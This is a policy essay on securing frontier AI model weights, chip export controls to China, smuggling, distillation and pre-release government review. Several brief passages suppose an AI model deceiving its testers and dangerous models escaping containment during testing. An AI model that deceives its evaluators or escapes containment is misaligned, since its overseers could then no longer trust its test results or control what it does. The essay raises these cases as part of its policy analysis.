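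Limits on outgoing data slow theft because frontier models are so large. Stealing a two-terabyte model over a connection of one gigabyte per second would take about 33 minutes. If the hardware allows only one megabyte per second, it would take 23 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice. Answers to customers are mostly short text and need far less capacity. Even so, some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be ineffective and would badly harm legitimate use, while others considered them extremely useful.

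These defences protect the ideas behind a model much less than they protect its weights, because limits on outgoing data would not stop someone from revealing an idea in conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to design know-how, identifies 44 kinds of attack and proposes a separate five-level scale. Weight security also does not prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers without copying the weights.

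### How far to trust the levels

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined major state. They disagreed most about measures that would slow down a company's work, such as limiting access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer.

They also agreed more about which measures belonged at a given level than about which mattered most. The surveys of AI experts had the same weakness, which makes it hard for a company that can afford only half the measures to choose among them. RAND does advise companies to have mature versions of one level's measures before spending heavily on the next.

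The feasibility scores describe a single operation against an average technology company, and an attacker who would probably fail once can still succeed by trying several times. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 20 attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent.

RAND also warns that its analysis may underestimate the threat, because governments keep most advanced attacks secret. The warning is reasonable, but the secrecy makes RAND's claims about SL4 and SL5 hard for outsiders to dispute. Its claims about ordinary attackers have much stronger support. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both companies had already given copies to outsiders, so these leaks are better evidence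 for controlling copies than for preparing against foreign spies.

### Where developers stand in 2026

Developers have been more willing to describe the threat than to say which attackers they could stop. Arnold (2025) notes in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly named Chinese industrial espionage as a primary concern. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* quotes AI companies calling on President Trump to confront "state-sponsored misuse and industrial espionage". Neither statement shows whether a company is at SL2 or SL4.

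Anthropic's September 2026 review of its agents' break-ins is more informative, although it isn't about theft. Incorrect configuration led to those break-ins, and RAND lists it among its 38 kinds of attack because it can bypass an otherwise good defence. The error shows that a leading developer can wrongly believe a system is isolated, although Anthropic's weight storage may be much better protected than its test environments.

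Outside groups describe the risk more bluntly. In August 2026 IFP wrote that well-resourced state-backed groups can steal model weights and that AI companies cannot currently prevent it. CSET describes the most advanced American models as vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party, which could quickly adapt them for its own purposes. Gladstone's 2025 findings about data centres are consistent with these assessments.

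These assessments are not fully independent. IFP relies on RAND's levels and cost estimates, and it also published *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal by Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, for a national effort to reach the top level. But major intelligence agencies have broken into each other, which is reason to doubt that a private company can keep one out, whether or not RAND's scale is reliable. The evidence on how security differs between companies is weaker. A published account of how far a hired team of attackers got towards the weights at each company would be more useful than another general warning.

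There was also no settled standard to measure the companies against. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that existing standards rarely recommend enough protection against leaked electronic signals except for classified sites, and that ordinary monitoring tools may be unable to handle the volume of data in an AI data centre. In July 2026 the federal standards agency, NIST, held a workshop on standards that were still under discussion (NIST, 2026). The SL5 Task Force presented a scheme for the top security level, RAND presented a standard for SL3, the middle of the levels it had proposed two years earlier, and CAISI presented a framework of its own. By August NIST had released a first draft of its own analysis, following a request in the AI Action Plan, according to the law-firm alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

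### Who would pay and who would enforce

A company has commercial reasons to protect its weights, but not to protect them as well as the country might want. IFP (2025) calls the industry's underinvestment in defences against states a market failure. Suppose, using invented figures, that better security costs a company $500 million and cuts the chance of a theft by 10 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion, the protection is worth only $200 million to it, so the company won't buy it. If the theft would also cost the rest of the country $10 billion, the protection is worth $1.2 billion in total, and someone should pay for it. This gap between private and public losses is the main argument for government involvement.

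The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025, is trying to make SL5, the top security level, achievable without requiring anyone to adopt it. Lisa Thiergart leads it with Philip Reiner, the chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described the aim as giving American labs the option of SL5 within three years. The task force now aims for 2028 or 2029. About 100 people work on its technical side, including security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre operators.

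Its draft standard begins with the measures that take longest to put in place, such as buildings and hardware, because a company can't quickly add a shielded building once it discovers that it needs one. Labs would pay most of the cost of adopting the standard, and no agency would punish them for ignoring it. Involving lab engineers makes the standard more likely to be workable, but it also gives the companies influence over how demanding it is.

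Protecting model weights may slow research as well as cost money. SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* considers what would happen if nobody can secure the high-speed connections between data centres. Staff might then have to move large amounts of data on physical media, which would severely limit or rule out training one model across several sites. The Task Force also doesn't know whether chips that meet its hardware requirements will be available in time. A developer that accepted such limits could fall behind competitors that did not, so a purely voluntary standard is weakest where its requirements are most demanding.

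IFP would give the government a larger role. It wants the military, the intelligence agencies, CAISI and federally funded research centres such as RAND to agree on guidelines for SL4 and SL5, and to build a prototype in a government facility. RAND estimates that a proof of concept would cost $37–50 million and a larger version $277–345 million. Funding would be both public and private, and AI companies, chipmakers or cloud providers could contribute the hardware.

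The larger version is cheap next to the $2 billion data centre that Gladstone's team toured. It would give the government somewhere to run a sensitive model in an emergency with much less risk of theft, and to test dangerous models with less risk of their escaping. But the pilot would be used to run models, not train them, so the original weights would remain exposed at the developer's site. The recommendation also includes no penalty for companies that disregard the guidelines. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests a similar small pilot, along with voluntary help from the National Security Agency in detecting threats.

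Feldman, Xiao and Dagher go further on responsibility in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Just Security, November 30, 2026). They argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. Under this principle, the federal government, rather than each company, would decide how much protection is enough and ensure that it is in place. The principle doesn't settle whether the government would pay for that protection or require companies to meet a standard at their own expense.

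President Trump had already taken a step in that direction with an executive order on AI security on June 2, 2026, and a national security memorandum four days later. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes them as a move away from the administration's earlier light touch. The memorandum directs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). An order to agencies does not itself place a duty on companies, and the proposals differ most over that duty.

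Arnold is clearest about imposing security requirements. He would leave low-risk models alone, require safety evaluations and secret weights for intermediate-risk models, and put high-risk models in government-audited data centres with federally vetted staff. The government would share the cost. The Future of Life Institute proposes a milder form of enforcement, making grid access conditional on security requirements that a company could refuse by giving up the privilege.

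RAND compared seven American compliance systems, from industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, to study who could set and enforce security rules for labs. It warns that excessively strict requirements could limit innovation and keep small firms out. Public funding would ease that problem but would also subsidise some of the world's richest companies. A reasonable compromise would be to require the highest security levels only for the most dangerous models, which few small firms train.

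### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Good security and outside scrutiny support each other up to a point. RAND requires outside reviews from SL2 upwards, and at SL3 it calls for elite external testers with access to the system's design and code. If only a company's own staff check its defences, it is likely to miss whatever they overlooked.

Security begins to conflict with third-party audits at SL4, where RAND's measures include putting the prevention of leaks ahead of other organisational goals. Such audits were among the most popular safeguards in the expert surveys, and a thorough auditor may need to retrain a model or examine its internal workings. Each additional person with that access is someone a foreign intelligence service could recruit. A controlled interface solves much of this problem by letting auditors run tests on the developer's computers without being able to copy the weights.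 Even then, requiring an American security clearance would exclude many academics and most foreign researchers, including staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested American models.

Vetting can also discourage whistleblowers. An employee who reports a danger may risk losing a clearance as well as a job, and other frontier labs might be unable to hire them without the clearance. Arnold would classify high-risk models and the methods of building them as state secrets. He has written at length about the harm done by excessive government secrecy, but he accepts that harm here because he thinks the threat is exceptional. An engineer who believes that one of these models is deceiving its testers could hardly describe the problem publicly without revealing something classified.

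The Future of Life Institute wants both strict security and a whistleblower programme for signs of lost control or negligent practices. The two are compatible if employees have a protected way to report classified concerns to someone with the power to act. That person would have to be outside the company, and preferably outside the agency responsible for the company's security, which may not want to hear that its own rules are hiding a problem.

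*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes independent examiners inside AI companies, modelled on the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. They could see secret material without making it public. This is probably the best available way to keep weights secure while allowing independent scrutiny, but the public would have to trust examiners whose full findings it couldn't read. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* that voluntary commitments are only a start and that security and safety both need enforceable standards and independent oversight. His view is useful evidence that safety campaigners aren't the only people who want scrutiny.

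Governments would avoid much of the conflict if they separated information that helps a thief from information that only embarrasses a company. Weights, access codes and details of the defences are useful to a thief, while a report that a model failed a safety test usually helps very little. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Noahpinion's reprint of an IFP report, takes a similar approach. It recommends public disclosure by default but accepts that some particularly sensitive information may be suitable only for the government.

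The Trump administration has drawn the line between secrecy and disclosure differently in its voluntary review of models before release. The AI Now Institute objects in *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that only participating companies may see the framework. The framework was still unpublished in October 2026, and Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Publishing a list of the kinds of model covered seems unlikely to help anyone steal one, though some test details may need protection.

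### Open-weight models

RAND says that securing particular copies of a model's weights is no longer useful once the weights are public, and that the decision to publish them should depend on whether the risks justify controlling access.

Neither group has a single position on whether to release model weights openly. The AI Action Plan, available from AGORA, encourages open-weight models and would help startups and academics get large-scale computing power. CSET recommends promoting open models to broaden participation, although it also warns about the theft of closed ones. Gladstone's 2024 plan, by contrast, urged the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights. In the 2023 survey, seven of the 51 respondents disagreed that labs should keep powerful models closed unless they could show that open release was safe.

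Seven people are too few to show why some specialists favour openness, but there is a strong case for opening most models. Researchers can study an open-weight model's internal workings and repeat one another's experiments without its developer's permission, which is especially valuable for safety research. A hospital can run the model on its own computers and keep patients' records in the building. Open models also make it harder for a few companies to decide who may use advanced AI and at what price.

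Some security writers share the last concern. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects that restricting access to frontier models leaves almost everyone outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington with little say. It also warns that attention to closed frontier models could draw effort away from basic cybersecurity, such as proper login controls and resistance to phishing.

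Restricting the release of model weights might achieve little if similar models are available elsewhere. IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier by around eight months, so withholding an American model's weights would usually only delay the spread of its abilities. If American developers stopped publishing weights, users who need them could turn to Chinese models, and the United States would lose influence without gaining much safety.

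The case against releasing model weights openly depends on publication being irreversible. If someone discovers a month after release that a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer can block that use of a closed model but cannot recall an open one. An eight-month delay can also matter a great deal if defenders use it to fix vulnerable software or stock up on vaccines. Delay is therefore worthwhile for a model with a dangerous new ability, but mostly pointless for one that adds nothing to what people can already download.

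The same assessment could therefore determine both whether a model can be published and how well it must be secured. Publishing a model dangerous enough to need SL4 would defeat the purpose of protecting it, while one that is safe to publish doesn't need SL4 for public safety, though its owner may still want to protect a commercial secret. The Action Plan can therefore consistently encourage open weights and ask for high-security data centres, as long as someone decides before release which models belong in which category. The seven dissenters in 2023 might still object to the burden of proof. As Gladstone warned, tests cannot prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so a rule that required such proof would end the open release of powerful models.

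## Export controls on AI chips

A shortage of chips might stop a rival from training its own frontier model, which protecting weights does not do. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to keep the best AI chips, and the machines for making them, away from China. Authors in both groups support the policy but have different goals for it.

### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence. It measures chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since October 2023, any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for export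 to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so its controls can apply to chips that Nvidia designs in California and has made in Taiwan. The buyer's ownership matters much more than where the chips are made. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that an exporter needs a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself operates elsewhere.

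Restricting finished chips would achieve little if China could make equally good ones, so BIS also controls chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Another rule requires foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, to presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless they have good grounds to think otherwise. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to order chips through a front company. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that this rule and the wider chip controls of January 2025 were parts of one effort to close off China's access to advanced chips.

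With fewer chips, a rival trains smaller models, runs fewer experiments and serves fewer users, but the effect on its best model can look small. Suppose, for illustration, that the effective compute behind the best models, counting both extra chips and better algorithms, grows tenfold a year. A rival that knows the same algorithms but has a fifth of the compute is then log₁₀(5), or about 0.7 years, behind, which is a little over eight months. With a tenth of the compute, it is a year behind. The effect on deployment is larger, because a rival with a fifth of the chips can run only a fifth as many copies of a given model for as long as the ratio lasts. Chip controls may therefore limit how widely a country can use AI more than they limit the quality of its best system.

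Export controls also take years to have their full effect, since chips already in the country keep working. The Institute for Progress (IFP) found that older generations of chips had stayed in use for frontier training for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. By the four-year measure, chips that China bought just before the 2022 controls remained useful until 2026.

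### Four years of changing rules

Nvidia responded to the first controls by designing slightly weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits. BIS tightened the limits a year later to close such loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide tiered licensing system for chips and controls on some model weights. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it, but that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally withdraw the rule until November 2026. A Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), says this delay let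 billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips flow to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

Meanwhile the administration had made it easier to sell chips directly to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, limits that allow the H200 but exclude Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. An American laboratory must test the chips before export. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any American order, and total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received.

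Oddly, under the rule, BIS would consider an H200 shipment to a data centre in China on its merits but would still, by default, refuse the same shipment to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the third quarter of 2026 and then stopped, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). By then the US government was tightening the controls again, amid a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with all export rules.

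### Rented chips and tracked chips

Chinese developers can train models on chips in Thailand or Malaysia by renting time on them over the internet. The export controls dealt poorly with this until November 19, 2026, when a new rule took effect. It requires a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence or face future restrictions. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company.

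Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. By the arithmetic behind Gladstone's breakout timeline, that many chips would take a little over two years to train a GPT-4 equivalent. The limit applies to each data centre, or to several that work as one. A Chinese firm could still rent smaller numbers of chips at unconnected sites, which would be awkward for training one large model but adequate for answering customers' questions.

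The rule exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use, on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat. Some of China's leading AI developers are also retailers or social media companies, so the exemption will only work if someone checks how the chips are used. When the government formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule, it also removed the rule's special category for model weights, although it had used export law against models themselves in June.

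Congress may soon tighten export controls further. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the three bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, address remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking tools from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring of advanced chips abroad.

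One way to track a chip is to send it a signal and time the reply. Data travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could answer a server in Singapore in as little as 3 milliseconds. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26. A fast reply proves that the chip is nearby, as long as the chip carries a secret key that stops another machine from answering for it. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because network congestion can also cause the delay.

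The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not put this in writing, but on November 30 it announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to install software that can track the chips for government audits, which makes the claim of infeasibility harder to believe.

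The bill may still turn out weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" inspections. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is a good one, since an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can hide chips or borrow others to replace missing ones. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement, and the requirement would do nothing to locate chips already smuggled to China.

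### A lasting lead or fewer developers

Scott opened the December hearing by saying there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence", and that the United States must not lose it. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, disagrees with him about much else, and told the hearing that she wants to rein in AI development generally. But she also says, in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), that she has not met one American who thinks the Chinese military should be able to use American AI technology against the United States. The security case for export controls is that China should have less computing power than the United States for as long as possible.

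Catastrophic-risk authors have a different reason to care about chips. Algorithms can spread through conversation, but a frontier training run needs a building full of hardware that very few companies can make. If only a handful of organisations can assemble that hardware, a government can monitor them, and only a few parties need to agree to slow down. A longer lead also gives the leader more time for safety work, if it chooses to use it that way. The Future of Life Institute has backed the ENFORCE Act, a 2024 bill to give the Commerce Department clearer authority over exports of AI systems themselves. Without survey evidence on export controls, positions like the institute's show what some organisations want but don't establish whether most specialists agree.

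Both the national-security and catastrophic-risk rationales support keeping Blackwell chips out of China, but they differ on how to treat chips used by American companies. The November rule exempts American companies operating in the five high-risk countries. This exemption makes sense if the worry is Chinese access, but an American data centre in Malaysia also needs monitoring if the worry is that someone will build a system nobody can control. Security authors would generally be content if the United States had ten times China's computing power and used it as fast as it could. Many catastrophic-risk authors would consider that a poor result, because the controls would have removed a competitor without making the remaining developers more careful.

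### Smuggled chips and the compute gap

Smuggling has noticeably increased China's supply of AI chips. *Diversion and resale* (Juniewicz 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates with 90 percent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. The low end comes from indictments and investigative journalism, which together account for nearly 300,000. That is about a quarter of what China obtained legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic supply of around 1.2 million. Smuggled chips therefore make up roughly a third of a total of about 1.9 million at the median estimate, about 20 percent of the total at the low end, and nearly 60 percent at the high end.

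Customs records also suggest that chips are being smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain that way. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that smuggling happens. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he told senators that the chips had leaked from "our customers' customers' customer", but insisted that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted any.

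Estimates of China's total computing power are rougher. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports about 2.7 million H100-equivalents from counting chips and about 2.8 million from estimating how much computing China's AI companies would need for their work. The second method involves a good deal of guesswork, so the close match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Both figures are higher than Epoch's, partly because the chip count includes computing power Chinese firms rent from Western clouds.

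Even the higher figures are small by American standards. Epoch AI found that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is about as much computing power as China had accumulated by the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites IFP's estimate that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, while Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. Huawei's output would be 1 to 2 percent of American production.

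China trails the United States by much less in model performance than in chip supply. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind the American frontier since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. IFP's figure of eight months is similar. But Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) describes a Stanford report that puts the performance gap between the best models at only 2.7 percent.

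The two measures can both be right. If one model gets 95 percent of a test right and another gets 92, the scores are close, but the weaker model makes 60 percent more mistakes, and its developer might need half a year to fix them. Results also depend on who picks the tests. The Chinese company Moonshot published 35 benchmark results when it released Kimi K3 in July 2026. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Developers have an incentive to choose tests that suit their own models, so K3's losses on the other 23 suggest a real gap.

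None of these numbers isolates the effect of the controls. Epoch's series starts after the controls began, so it has no earlier period for comparison. In the first years of the series, Chinese developers also had stockpiled chips, weaker chips that could be sold legally, smuggled chips and rented ones. There is strong evidence that the controls have reduced China's supply of chips, but the claim that they have slowed its best models is mostly inferred from the importance of compute.

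### Distillation

A developer short of chips can partly make up for the shortage through distillation. It opens accounts with an American company, often a great many, and sends the company's model large numbers of questions on subjects such as programming and mathematics. It then trains its own model to produce similar answers. The American company has already paid for the trial and error that taught its model to answer well, so the developer gets much of the benefit for the price of the subscriptions and a fairly modest amount of training.

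On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is a standard technique and not in itself illegal, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it on those grounds in talks that July. However, OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

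Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in November 2026, Reuters quotes an unnamed American official who says Washington considers distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since the official's account makes China's progress look borrowed and the developers would prefer credit for their own engineering.

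Two points favour the more modest account. First, distillation improves a model that a developer already has. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and was by far the largest open-weight model at its release, so Moonshot needed a great deal of computing power to build and run it, whatever it learned from American models afterwards. Second, a company that relies on distillation has to wait for the stronger model to become available, so distillation can help it follow closely but not take the lead.

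If the American official is right, the chip controls have worked better than the seven-month gap suggests, and the weak point is the developers' customer accounts. The obvious remedy is to check customers' identities. As some of Uuk and colleagues' respondents objected, this wouldn't stop a state, but it might make copying at this scale slower and more expensive. Withholding a model from the public would work better but would cost its developer most of the revenue.

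### Domestic chips, diplomacy and the race

Critics have long warned that export controls would push China to build its own chip industry, and the warning has some merit. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, would be able to process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own factories, and SemiAnalysis expects that the two companies could eventually meet a large part of Chinese demand.

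But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and its output is growing from a very low base. SMIC is expected to expand 1.8-fold over two years, while worldwide sales of AI computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold each year, or more than sixfold over two. The comparison is inexact, since a better chip design gets more computing power out of each wafer, but it suggests that China could expand quickly and still fall further behind. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that in 2025 China's home-made chips were often defective and spread thinly among many developers. The objection is strongest against a policy that blocks chips but allows sales of chipmaking machines, because that gives China both a reason to build its own chips and the means to do it. This is why the MATCH Act may matter more in the long run than a ban on Blackwell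 sales.

Another worry is that controls damage cooperation on safety. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Even so, in September Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The remote-access rule took effect on the day they met in Shenzhen in November, and they still agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

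These promises require fairly little of either country, and a treaty that limited training would require far more. The meeting also left the chip dispute unresolved. Still, the events of 2026 count against the claim that China will refuse to discuss AI safety while the controls remain. A subtler danger is that Washington might trade the controls away. President Trump has threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier high-level meetings with Beijing, and the United States can't base a lasting lead on restrictions it uses as bargaining leverage.

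The controls could also intensify the race. Chinese leaders may see them as proof that America intends to hold their country back, and respond with a crash programme with little safety testing. An 18-month ban might even encourage American companies to rush while it lasts. There is hardly any direct evidence for or against these effects. The best counterargument is that a crash programme needs chips, so the controls limit what China can do even if it becomes more determined. This is fairly convincing about China, but it doesn't address the risk that American companies would rush.

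### The case for selling

Some people who care just as much about American power think the United States should sell China more chips. They argue that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software stay dependent on an American supplier, that every H200 they buy is a sale Huawei loses, and that the revenue funds the next generation of chips. The January 2026 rule reflects this thinking, since BIS justified it as protecting the national security benefits of American leadership in AI.

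The US government remains divided over export controls on AI chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that four agencies had favoured blacklisting Megaspeed but that the Commerce Department, which had the final say, had not. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) stated, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Trump called both positions acceptable. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that Nvidia and Huang had been key in making the case for selling to China, and that the scandal had called that case into question.

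The scandal doesn't refute the salesman's argument for keeping China dependent on American chips, but the argument has weaknesses. Dependence is useful only if Washington is prepared to cut off the supply, and chips already delivered would keep working for years. The number of chips sold also matters. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, the January rule's cap would have allowed another 500,000 to go to China, about three-quarters of the median estimate for everything smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025.

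Selling AI chips widely to other countries is much easier to defend than selling them to China. Chips sold in Brazil or Indonesia earn the same revenue and spread the same software, and they add to China's computing power only if someone diverts them or rents them to Chinese firms. Exporters have as much to gain from reliable tracking as supporters of strict controls do, because a company that can prove where its chips are has a better case for selling more of them.

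## Licensing and government review before release

Chip controls affect who can build a frontier model, but American companies can still decide when a finished model is safe enough to sell. A government can leave that decision to them, ask for information about it, or make it itself. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order expressly stating that it did not create a licensing requirement for AI models. Ten days later, his Commerce Department imposed a license requirement that took two of the world's most capable models offline.

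### From disclosure to permission

| Arrangement | What the developer has to do | Position in the United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Explain publicly how it assesses and limits dangers | Law in California, and in New York from January 2027 |
| Incident reporting | Tell a government what has gone wrong | Law in California, and in New York from January 2027 |
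| Voluntary testing | Let officials test a model, if it agrees to | Agreements between CAISI and the leading labs |
| Required audit | Let an independent body examine it | Law in Illinois, with audits from 2028 |
| Required review | Submit each model to the government before release | Proposals only |
| Licence | Get permission to train or release a model | Proposals, and one emergency order in June 2026 |

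Voluntary testing is hard to place on this scale because a company that agrees to it may reveal much more than a reporting law would require, while a company that declines reveals nothing. Required review can also look a lot like licensing. The clearest difference is that if the government doesn't respond, a developer under review can usually go ahead once a deadline passes, while a developer that needs a licence has to keep waiting.

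Security authors and safety specialists both support disclosure. CNAS's *Sovereign Agents* recommends mandatory transparency and incident reporting, and incident reporting was among the most popular measures in the expert surveys. The AI Action Plan relies on voluntary testing. Safety specialists almost unanimously favour audits, and some security authors, such as Arnold, want government audits for high-risk models.

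Fewer people have argued for review or licensing. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls for a required review by an independent agency. He works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to continue the work of his 2021 commission. Gladstone's 2024 plan, a security-oriented report, goes further and contains the most detailed licensing proposal. It proposes an agency called FAISA that would license training itself. The expert surveys didn't cover licensing.

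There is also a case for stopping well short of licensing for now. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend avoiding overregulation in the short term while building up the government's capacity. They argue that some policies reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. Reporting and testing seem to fit best, since they give officials information they would need to run a licensing system competently.

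### CAISI and the order of June 2

CAISI belongs to NIST, the standards agency inside the Commerce Department. It has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI has completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. Developers sometimes give CAISI a version with weakened safeguards, and testing it shows what the model could do if its normal safeguards failed.

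The administration became more interested in such tests after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock describes a remarkable shift among officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. In May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying a security review of new models before release, and compared it to the Food and Drug Administration's drug approval process.

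The comparison with drug approval has limits, as Just Security explains. Scientists can test a drug with a known formula, but a model behaves differently after further training, with different users or when connected to other systems. A model that a regulator approved in March might be quite different by June, even though the original weights hadn't changed.

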